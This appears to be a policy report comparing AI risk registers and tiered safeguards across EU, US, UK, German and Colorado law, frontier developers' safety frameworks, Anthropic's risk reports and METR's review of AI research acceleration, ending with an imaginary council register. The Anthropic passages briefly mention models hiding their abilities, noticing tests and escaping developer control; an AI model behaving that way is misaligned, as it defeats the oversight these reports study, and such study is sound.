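A public authority that starts using a system in November 2027 will have until August 2030, the last date in the table, to meet the high-risk rules, unless the developer changes the design significantly. A private company in the same position may never have to meet them. The exemption applies to the type and model of the system, so a developer can keep selling new copies of an unchanged design. Deployers therefore have a reason to keep an old system when a safer one becomes available.

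For now, a European city that uses AI to decide on benefits must obey the prohibitions, some transparency rules and data protection law. It must also take measures to help its staff understand AI, though the 2026 amendments make clear that it doesn't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. Article 27 doesn't yet require it to assess the effect on people's rights. Nobody can say how well those assessments work, because the first compulsory ones are a year away.

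### American inventories and high-impact AI

US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI systems every year, with exceptions for the military and the intelligence agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in the president's office, sets the rules. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, has a single upper tier called high-impact AI. A system belongs there if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety.

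Agencies have considerable discretion in interpreting "principal basis". Suppose an AI system flags 1,000 benefit claims for investigation and an official then decides each case. The agency could say that the official's judgement was the principal basis for every refusal, even if officials almost always agreed with the system. OMB limits this discretion by listing purposes it presumes to be high-impact, but an agency may still decide that a particular use on the list is not high-impact.

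Agencies must follow minimum practices for high-impact systems. They have to test each system before they use it, complete an impact assessment, and monitor the system for problems. They must also train its operators, provide human oversight, offer a way to appeal where appropriate, and seek feedback from users and the public. Agencies had a year to comply, until April 2026, and are supposed to stop using any system that doesn't meet these requirements.

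An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a practice after deciding in writing that it would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer works for the agency that wants the waiver, so the decision is not independent. The agency must review the waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary. Small pilot projects can also be exempt. Publishing waivers is a good idea that the other schemes could copy, because it shows where an agency put a system in the top tier and then left out a safeguard.

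The combined inventory for 2024, as first released, listed 1,757 uses of AI. Agencies had placed 227 of them (13%) in the rights and safety categories that preceded the "high-impact AI" category. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the number of AI uses at 11 agencies almost doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

A long inventory isn't necessarily accurate. A 2023 GAO review found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 out of 20 agencies. If agencies can't list their systems correctly, their counts of high-impact systems are probably wrong too.

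### The UK standard

The UK launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government departments in 2024. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly.

Each record has two tiers, which reflect the level of detail rather than the size of the risk. The first is a short description for general readers. The second covers who is responsible for the tool, how it works, what data it uses and how people are involved in its decisions. It also has a risk section, where the department lists its impact assessments and describes the main risks and what it has done about them.

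The department doesn't have to score risks, and nothing it writes triggers a safeguard. A tool that might wrongly stop someone's benefits is recorded on the same template as one that answers questions about opening hours. This avoids the false precision of a risk matrix, but readers have to work out which records they should worry about.

For a long time, departments published few records. *Use of AI in Government*, a March 2025 report by the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, found that they had published only 33 by January of that year. The committee was concerned that slow progress would damage public trust. Departments are also allowed to leave out information that they could withhold under freedom of information law.

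The standard isn't compulsory for councils, so it doesn't require an English council that uses AI to rank applications for social housing to publish anything about the system. As a Category 1 responder, the same council must publish at least part of its assessments of flood and fire risks. Under data protection law, it would also have to assess the AI system's risks to personal data, but it wouldn't have to publish that assessment.

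### What researchers found in German registers

Registration is voluntary in Germany, which has no national register of public-sector AI. At least five federal and state platforms publish information about AI systems, and in June 2026 Peljto and colleagues published an audit of the two main ones. Public bodies describe their own systems on the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten (MaKI, "marketplace of AI opportunities"). The Plattform Lernende Systeme (PLS), a government-funded platform for research and industry, lists 1,305 projects.

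The team judged the two platforms against a 2025 proposal for a German register by Anna Lorenz, which the campaign group AlgorithmWatch published. The proposal has 30 fields, nine of them about risk. For each kind of assessment, one field records whether the organisation did it and another records the result. The team turned the proposal's goals into checklists and compared them with what the public could see on the platforms. It marked each item "yes", "no", "partially" or, where an outsider couldn't tell, "no access".

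Both platforms did fairly well on basic facts, such as a system's purpose. They did badly on risk:

- PLS publishes no risk classification, risk assessment or list of identified risks.
- MaKI gives some systems a risk category but doesn't explain how anyone reached it.
- MaKI has fields for data protection assessments, and they were empty for every system the team analysed, with no reason given.
- MaKI also has fields for affected people, oversight and safeguards, but public bodies fill them in inconsistently.

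An empty field in a register could mean that nobody did an assessment, that the law didn't require one, or that somebody did one and kept it private, and a reader can't tell which. Peljto and colleagues cite a survey of 34 registers in the EU that recommends making public bodies explain why information is missing.

The team also couldn't find any entries from the federal criminal police or the federal police, despite credible reports that German police forces use AI. In May 2026 MaKI listed 115 active systems and 205 others that were planned, in development or being retired. (A footnote in the study says that two-thirds of the entries are operational, but these figures give 36%.)

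The researchers audited the platforms only from the outside and gave every checklist item equal weight, so a missing logo counted as much as a missing rights assessment. They acknowledge these limits and warn against reading their charts as a complete score. It is also a little unfair to judge PLS as a register of government AI, since it wasn't designed to be one. The empty risk fields in MaKI are more telling, because MaKI is presented as a transparency register and already has a place for the information.

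Peljto and colleagues recommend combining the best parts of the two platforms into one national register, with public transparency as its main purpose and clear rules about which systems it must include. They want it to contain detailed risk and impact assessments, a named contact for each system and a way for the public to comment on entries. They also want the operators to publish how they check the data. Collecting risk information at registration would save public bodies from gathering it again later.

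Compulsory registration wouldn't guarantee good entries. According to the study, in most registers the deployer writes its own entry, and nobody independent has to verify it.

The Netherlands has had a national register since December 2022, with mixed results. Peljto and colleagues report that Nieuwenhuizen (2024) found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and only 5% of entries included a fundamental-rights assessment. Regulators and campaign groups told Nieuwenhuizen that the information was of limited use to them. But filling in the register, which Nieuwenhuizen called a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", also made civil servants think about whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks.

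That is some evidence against the view that risk documents only protect the people who write them. It suggests that writing an entry may do more good than publishing it. A private register might have much of the same effect, though officials might take less care over an entry that nobody else would read.

### Does a higher tier lead to stronger safeguards?

No published study seems to show that putting a system in a higher tier leads officials to do more. The rules clearly demand more for a Level III system in Canada or a high-impact system in the United States, but that isn't evidence that officials do more in practice. The Dutch finding is about whether a system is registered at all, and doesn't compare tiers.

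Canada would be the best place to study this. A researcher could compare systems just above the 50% line, where a person must make the final decision, with systems just below it. The two groups should be similar in most other ways, so the level could explain any difference in how carefully people reviewed decisions. But there are few assessments to compare. If the 22 published by August 2024 had scores spread evenly from 0 to 169, only one or two would be within five points of the line.

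Departments also choose their own answers, and may try to keep their scores below the boundary of a higher level, which would make the comparison less reliable. The published results give the score before and after the 15% deduction, so anyone could count how many systems the deduction moved to a lower level and check whether an unusual number of scores fall just short of a boundary. With more assessments, this would be an easy way to test whether the levels reflect risk or departments' wish to avoid work.

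A study would then have to find out how officials used the safeguards. A rule that a person makes the final decision achieves little if that person has 30 seconds for each case and approves everything. A researcher could look at how often reviewers overrule the system, how often appeals succeed, and whether the department ever changed or dropped a system because of its assessment. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, treat the response to the evidence as the most important question about such assessments. They worked on a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José, California, and a newspaper ran a front-page story about the pilot before they had finished. In a case like that, it would be hard to separate the effect of the assessment from the effect of bad publicity.

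## What must companies that use or release AI assess and publish?

Most private companies that use AI don't have to publish anything about its risks. The EU AI Act's main duties for deployers won't apply until December 2027, and in the United States such duties come mainly from individual cities and states. Companies that build the most capable models have to publish much more, but their documents focus on catastrophes, such as a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help, and barely cover harms to individuals, such as a hiring tool wrongly rejecting an applicant.

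### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. It applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, and must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

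The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8, the threshold American regulators have long used as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that posted a ratio of 0.5 could keep using the tool without breaking this law, although a rejected candidate might use the figure to sue under another one. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, or whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

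Several employers that use the same tool may also share an audit of their combined data, which can hide harm concentrated at one employer. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine select half of each group, but the tenth selects 50 men and only 30 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.6 at the tenth employer but 0.96 (48% ÷ 50%) in the pooled data, and all ten could publish the pooled ratio.

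Few employers have posted an audit or a notice about the tool. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these documents as job applicants would. Of 391 employers, 18 (about 5%) had posted an audit and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law applies to it. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A company that gave the tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% would be exempt and wouldn't have to explain this to anyone. An applicant who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the company uses no such tool, uses an exempt one, or is ignoring the law.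 Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

The audits that employers did post looked good, with nearly all the ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that saw a bad result could also have decided that its tool was exempt. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may help explain the pattern. The posted audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

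The narrow definition reasonably spares a small company the cost of an audit when a tool plays only a minor part in its decisions, but nobody checks whether the part is as minor as the company says.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. A New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 found that the department had received only two complaints in two years. Staff at the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls. The auditors also found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies that the department had already reviewed, where it had found one problem.

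Complaints are more likely to expose a dirty restaurant than a flawed hiring tool, because rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them, let alone that it ranked other people like them badly.

### Colorado's law

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, covering AI used for important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, education and health care. It would have required deployers to use reasonable care and to assess each high-risk system every year, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Most deployers would also have had to publish a summary of the high-risk systems they used and how they managed the risk of discrimination. That summary would have been close to a public risk register for private deployers.

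Colorado's original AI law never took effect. In May 2026, nearly seven weeks before it was due to start, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Polis had expressed "reservations" when signing the original law, according to the privacy group EPIC in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and attempts to amend it in 2025 had failed. The law firm Proskauer, which advises employers, describes the original requirements as "onerous".

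The new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. It applies when automated technology "materially influences" an important decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Companies must keep records, tell people about the technology, give them information after an unfavourable decision, and offer human review or reconsideration. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

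These rights help someone who has been refused a job or a flat and wants to know why. They are less useful for finding patterns across many decisions. If one screening tool wrongly rejected the same kind of applicant at 50 companies, each applicant could ask for a review, but no company would have to look for the pattern beforehand, and none could see the rejections at the other 49.

A separate section of the law may do more to prevent harm. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, developers and deployers can each be liable for unlawful discrimination in proportion to their fault, and the law voids contract terms that shield either from liability for its own share. A developer can't use its terms of service to make an employer pay for the developer's mistakes, so both have a reason to test the tool.

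Colorado's deployers still have none of these duties in early December 2026. The new law starts on 1 January 2027, but the state may not be able to enforce it at first because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged it in court. The legal news site LawFuel reported that enforcement was on hold until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI would not file until the state had finished writing its rules. The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws.

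### How developers use capability tiers

The largest developers publish a different kind of document, usually called a frontier safety framework ("frontier" models are the most capable ones). Twelve companies had published one by late 2025, after a 2024 summit in Seoul. These frameworks are the closest private-sector equivalent to a risk tier that triggers safeguards.

Most use a **capability threshold**, a description of something dangerous that a model might be able to do. The company tests each new model against the threshold, and if the model reaches it, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal version in which the company measures both how dangerous the model is and how well the safeguards work. If the danger passes a set level, the safeguards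 must meet a set level too, and the company should pause if it can't achieve that.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, has two main thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

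The tier depends on what the model could do rather than on a guess at how likely a disaster is. Like the tiers for chemical sites, it therefore avoids some of the problems with risk matrices. But the developer still sets the threshold, chooses the tests and marks the results.

A higher tier has led to stronger safeguards in at least one clear case. In May 2025 Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it was applying stricter protections to its new model, Claude Opus 4, including filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic hadn't established that the model had reached the threshold for these protections, but acted because it could no longer rule this out. The Canadian questionnaire treats uncertainty in the opposite way.

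Capability tiers help much less with ordinary harm. Neither the health chatbot that gives bad advice about one medicine nor a model that wrongly refuses benefit claims would come near any of these thresholds. The same model can also be harmless in one company's product and dangerous in another's, and testing its capabilities before release can't show which company will use it badly.

### What the EU and California require

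Developers wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. The European Union and California have since made them part of the law, in different ways.

The European Commission published the EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties on these developers are binding, and signing gives them a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

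One of the chapter's stated principles is that the amount of scrutiny, and especially the detail in documents and reports, should be proportionate to the systemic risk at each stage of a model's life. This principle applies mainly to assessment. A developer needn't repeat an assessment that is still valid, and can do a lighter one for a model at least as safe as one it has already assessed fully.

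The chapter also requires signatories to define risk tiers for their models, based mainly on capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached. They must explain how they will decide whether the risk is acceptable, allow a margin for error, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. In every case they must consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation of people. But the Code doesn't give a number for acceptable risk, so AI developers have no equivalent of HSE's ceilings on individual risk.

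California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. The table compares its main requirements with the Code's.

| | EU Code, safety chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue is above $500 million |
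| Safety framework | Full version to the EU's AI Office; public summary if needed to assess or reduce risk | Published in full apart from permitted redactions, with changes explained within 30 days |
| New model | Detailed report to the AI Office, normally by release; public summary on the same condition | Public report by release, with summaries of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
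| Serious incidents | Report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest penalty | For breaking the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The EU relies on an expert regulator, which makes its arrangement closer to the one for hazardous sites. California relies more on the public. It lets companies redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Companies must describe the kind of material they removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an official could later check whether a redaction was justified.

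SB 53 requires the largest developers to send summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, to California's Office of Emergency Services. This agency co-ordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. British developers have no similar duty to report to UK emergency planners.

The law covers only "catastrophic risks", which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. If a model shared by a hundred councils stopped working, that would probably not count, even if many families went without money as a result.

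Publishing a framework under SB 53 also gives a company a reason to be vague. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to pause development when a model scores 60% on a certain test. Power's argument about defensive wording therefore applies to these frameworks too.

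This may not matter much, because the $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the developers with most of the duties. An embarrassing court case could cost them more.

### How specific are the frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues assessed what the frameworks commit companies to do by scoring 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, along with any relevant quotations and a suggestion for improvement, so a company can identify exactly what it disagrees with.

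Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and Cohere had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company copied the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
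| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The last column matters more than the low totals because a company can't easily argue that a promise is impractical when a competitor has already made it. The gap is widest in governance, perhaps because companies can borrow rules about audits and boards from other industries, while nobody has a mature method for estimating the risk from a new AI model. Even so, seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

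Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already listed. Emergency planners missed tower block fires and a non-influenza pandemic for the same reason. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Outsiders can't judge whether a company's safeguards are proportionate if it hasn't said how much risk is too much.

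The frameworks also left companies a lot of discretion when it mattered most. Under many of them, the company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision. Some later versions weakened earlier commitments without explanation.

There is a reasonable case for this flexibility, because AI changes quickly and a rule written two years ago might now require a useless precaution and omit a necessary one. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic, and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

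Several companies also judge their risk relative to competitors. They argue that if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, holding back a second one prevents little harm. That may well be true of any single release, but every company could use the same argument, and standards across the industry would then fall to those of the least careful developer.

The study scored what companies had written, so a company's practice could be better or worse than its score. It checked whether a commitment was present, so a weak one might earn nearly as much credit as a good one. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgement. The team worked at SaferAI, which campaigns for better risk management in AI, and took its criteria from a 2025 proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study. A different team might reasonably have weighted the criteria differently, though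 it would probably still have found the same vague wording.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports alongside its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The reports are closer to risk register entries than any framework is, because they apply the company's thresholds to actual models and rate the result.

METR, an outside nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed parts of both reports published so far. Its review of the February report (METR, 2026) examined the section on automated research and development. One fear is that AI that does research could help build its own successors, so that capabilities grow faster than people can make them safe. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low.

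METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the published evidence didn't support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about what its model could do. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR accepted the rating only because of other evidence, some of which appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

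This distinction would be useful for any risk register. A reader who saw only the words "very low" would have learned the correct rating but not that it came from a weak method, and would have had no warning that the same method could later give a wrong one.

The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and has 186 pages. It covers both released and unreleased models. The section on misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, breaks its argument into eight numbered claims, so a critic can dispute one step without disputing the whole. It also lists ways the argument might be wrong, such as models hiding their abilities or noticing that they are being tested. London's register of emergencies, by comparison, gives a score and a list of controls but no argument connecting them.

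*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cyber security specialists, reports that two of the four ratings rose, though neither went above "low". Anthropic raised the rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that an automated filter had had an unnoticed gap for eleven months. The stuck gauge at Buncefield was likewise a safeguard that was in place but not working. Investigators found that fault after an explosion, whereas Anthropic disclosed its own in a routine report.

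Disclosures like this persuaded some sceptics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, often a critic of AI companies, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had at first doubted the value of these reports but had been wrong. Anthropic had revealed alarming information it didn't have to disclose.

### Was research twice as fast?

The most disputed part of the August report was again about automated research. Anthropic wrote that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic also said its AI model, Claude, wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products. The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress.

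METR then spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, checking how fast Anthropic was actually improving its models. Its staff interviewed about 15 people at the company and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and unreleased models' scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and that METR accepted no payment but did get free use of Anthropic's models.

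METR could also read the private version of the August report, which was less definite than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

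In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible summary of an estimate just below two, but it omitted the most important information for readers, that the estimate was very close to two and the true figure could easily be higher.

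*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's own main estimate. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence came from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

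Relying on staff opinion would have led to a very different answer. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these estimates little weight, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for it to run, and may learn nothing from it.

METR also had to separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as hiring. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. On that assumption, if the total rate was 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). If the total was 3 times, AI alone would have raised it to 2.6 times. Whether Anthropic had passed a factor of two depended partly on whether one counted all of the acceleration or only AI's share.

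A threshold of exactly two isn't very useful when the evidence is this uncertain. Flood planners have the same difficulty when a likelihood is just above or below 5%. The threshold is more useful as a warning to look harder, and the company should probably act on that warning when the estimate gets close to two.

### The redactions

Readers can't check most of this. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

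Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, according to Brinsa. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

The safety argument for Anthropic's redactions is that if AI research is speeding up dangerously, publishing instructions for speeding it up would make the problem worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. An outsider can't tell which reason explains a particular gap, an advantage the bank with the fraud detector also had.

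METR's terms reduced this problem a little. It could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that the evidence they can't see exists, much as they would with a list of excluded risks. METR still thought people had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

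Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had earlier worked under stricter terms when they reviewed another part of the August report for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or block its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a company's right to veto a review can influence it even if the company never uses that right, because a reviewer may soften a criticism to avoid a veto.

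Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get any assessment at all. Mowshowitz also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. If Congress kept the evidence confidential, this would address the company's main objection, because legislators could read it without competitors seeing it.

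### Anthropic's threshold statement

Anthropic announced on 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It made the announcement in an amended filing for its stock market listing. The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

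Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold applies whether a company sees the acceleration or expects it. Acting on a forecast is more cautious, and it is what a good emergency planner would do. But the wording also let Anthropic declare the threshold met without conceding that its current models had already reached it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment and the policy and thought it "looks like" the company had already crossed the threshold, Mowshowitz reports.

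Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much METR's findings influenced the decision. The company may have been planning the announcement anyway, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose risks. Still, the timing fits the pattern seen with the Toxics Release Inventory, where companies acted when they knew outsiders would soon see their figures.

### What publication and outside access each added

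Because Anthropic had said publicly in August that the speed-up was below two, METR had a specific claim to test, and readers could compare that claim with METR's findings. Publication also revealed the eleven-month gap in the filter, which outsiders had apparently not found. But the public report alone would have made Anthropic look more certain about the pace of research than it was.

Outside access corrected that impression. Once METR added scores from the internal models, it became much harder to argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate. As Mowshowitz points out, someone who looked only at released models could still argue that. METR could also see that the private report expressed more uncertainty than the public one, which readers could not have learned from the public report alone.

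But METR had this access because Anthropic chose to give it. The company could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to test the unreleased models itself. HSE can inspect a chemical plant without the company's permission and can close it, while METR can only publish its opinion.

The review took a modest amount of work, about 28 person-weeks (two and a half people for eleven weeks). A similar review of all 12 companies in Stelling and colleagues' study would take six or seven person-years. A regulator could do that every year for the developers of frontier models, but not for every employer with a hiring tool. New York City has struggled even to identify which employers should have posted an audit.

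## What would an AI deployer's register need for safeguards to follow from it?

Most deployers' registers would have to be simple enough for an outsider to check in an afternoon, because nobody could give every council and employer that uses AI the close review that METR gave Anthropic. The outsider would need to see what harm the deployer considered, how it estimated the risk, and which safeguard it then had to adopt.

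In the example register below, the council, its figures and the tier rule are imaginary. No law requires a register in this form, although several of its parts come from existing schemes and recent research.

### A council's repairs assistant

A council receives 40,000 housing repair requests a year, and an AI assistant marks each one urgent or routine. About 400 are urgent, such as reports of a gas smell or exposed wiring. A translation service turns messages in other languages into English before the assistant reads them.

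The council's rule applies to failures that could seriously injure someone. The tier depends on the miss rate, the share of urgent requests that the assistant marks as routine.

| Miss rate | Tier | Minimum safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | Low | Test the assistant again every year |
| 2% to under 5% | Medium | Test it every three months, and tell tenants to phone if they are in danger |
| 5% to under 10% | High | A person checks every request the assistant marks as routine |
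| 10% or more | Very high | A person sorts every request without the assistant |

The council runs the assistant on a year's urgent requests and gets these results:

| | Urgent requests | Missed | Miss rate | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 400 | About 12 | 3.1% | Medium |
| Written in English | 340 | 3 or 4 | 1% | Low |
| Machine-translated | 60 | 9 | 15% | Very high |

With a pooled entry, the council would run four tests a year and put a notice on its website. Each test would probably show about the same miss rate. The assistant would still miss about 12 urgent requests a year. Nine of them would be from tenants who had not written in English and might not be able to read the notice.

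With a split entry, staff would have to sort all the translated requests themselves. Suppose they sort 6,000 of these a year at £2.50 each and miss 1% of the urgent ones. The council would spend £15,000 and prevent 8.4 misses, at about £1,800 each. Checking the other 34,000 requests as well would cost £85,000 and prevent at most 3.4 misses, at £25,000 each. The council could see that checking the translated requests prevents far more misses per pound, but it might still decide to pay for the other checks to avoid a gas explosion.

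The pooled entry could also make the council spend too much. If the boundary between medium and high were 3% instead of 5%, staff would have to check nearly all 40,000 requests, which would cost about £100,000.

The safeguard could be useless if the officer reads only the English version of a request. If the translation service turns "I smell gas" into "the air is stale", the officer will make the same mistake as the assistant. The person sorting the request has to read the original or phone the tenant with an interpreter.

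### The full entry

| Column | What the council writes | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The assistant marks an urgent request as routine, so the repair comes too late | All of it |
| Likelihood and evidence | English: 1% of 340 urgent requests. Translated: 15% of 60 (true rate probably 8–26%) | The results, but not the test requests |
| Impact | Usually days without heat or water; at worst, death from gas, fire or electric shock | All of it |
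| Worst-affected group | Tenants whose requests go through machine translation | All of it |
| Shared suppliers | The assistant, the model it runs on and the translation service, with version numbers | The names, but not the versions |
| Tier | Translated: very high. English: low | All of it |
| Required safeguard | Staff sort every translated request from the original or by phone; yearly test for English | All of it |
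| Owner | Head of housing repairs | The post, but not the person's name |
| Review trigger | A new model or translation service; two missed urgent translated requests in a month; otherwise every year | All of it |
| Excluded risks | Tenants who exaggerate to get a faster visit (the council judges the cost to be small) | All of it |

### What each column is for

The scenario has to be something a person could count. "AI error" would not work, because nobody could say how often it happens. The scenario also has to keep causes and effects together. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, recommends recording a chain of causes as one linked scenario rather than as several independent events. Here a bad translation leads to a wrong label, which leads to a late repair. If the council listed these separately, each might look like a minor problem with quality or delays.

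The likelihood column needs evidence beside the number, because a bare "15%" could come from a careful test or from a guess. The council also has to test enough urgent translated requests. A random sample of 2,000 requests would contain about 20 urgent ones, only three of them translated, so the council would learn almost nothing about the group most at risk. Even with 60 urgent translated requests, the
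true miss rate is probably somewhere between 8% and 26%, so the correct tier could be high instead of very high, but is very unlikely to be medium or low.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than they are. It also says a register should record the assumptions behind each risk, the method used to find it and any later changes. If the council has no estimate for a group, it should put that group in the top tier until the group has been tested, which is the opposite of Canada's rule.

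Impact matters because a miss rate alone doesn't show how much harm a miss does. If the assistant sorted requests for new paint, the council could tolerate a 15% miss rate, and a sensible regulator would set much higher boundaries.

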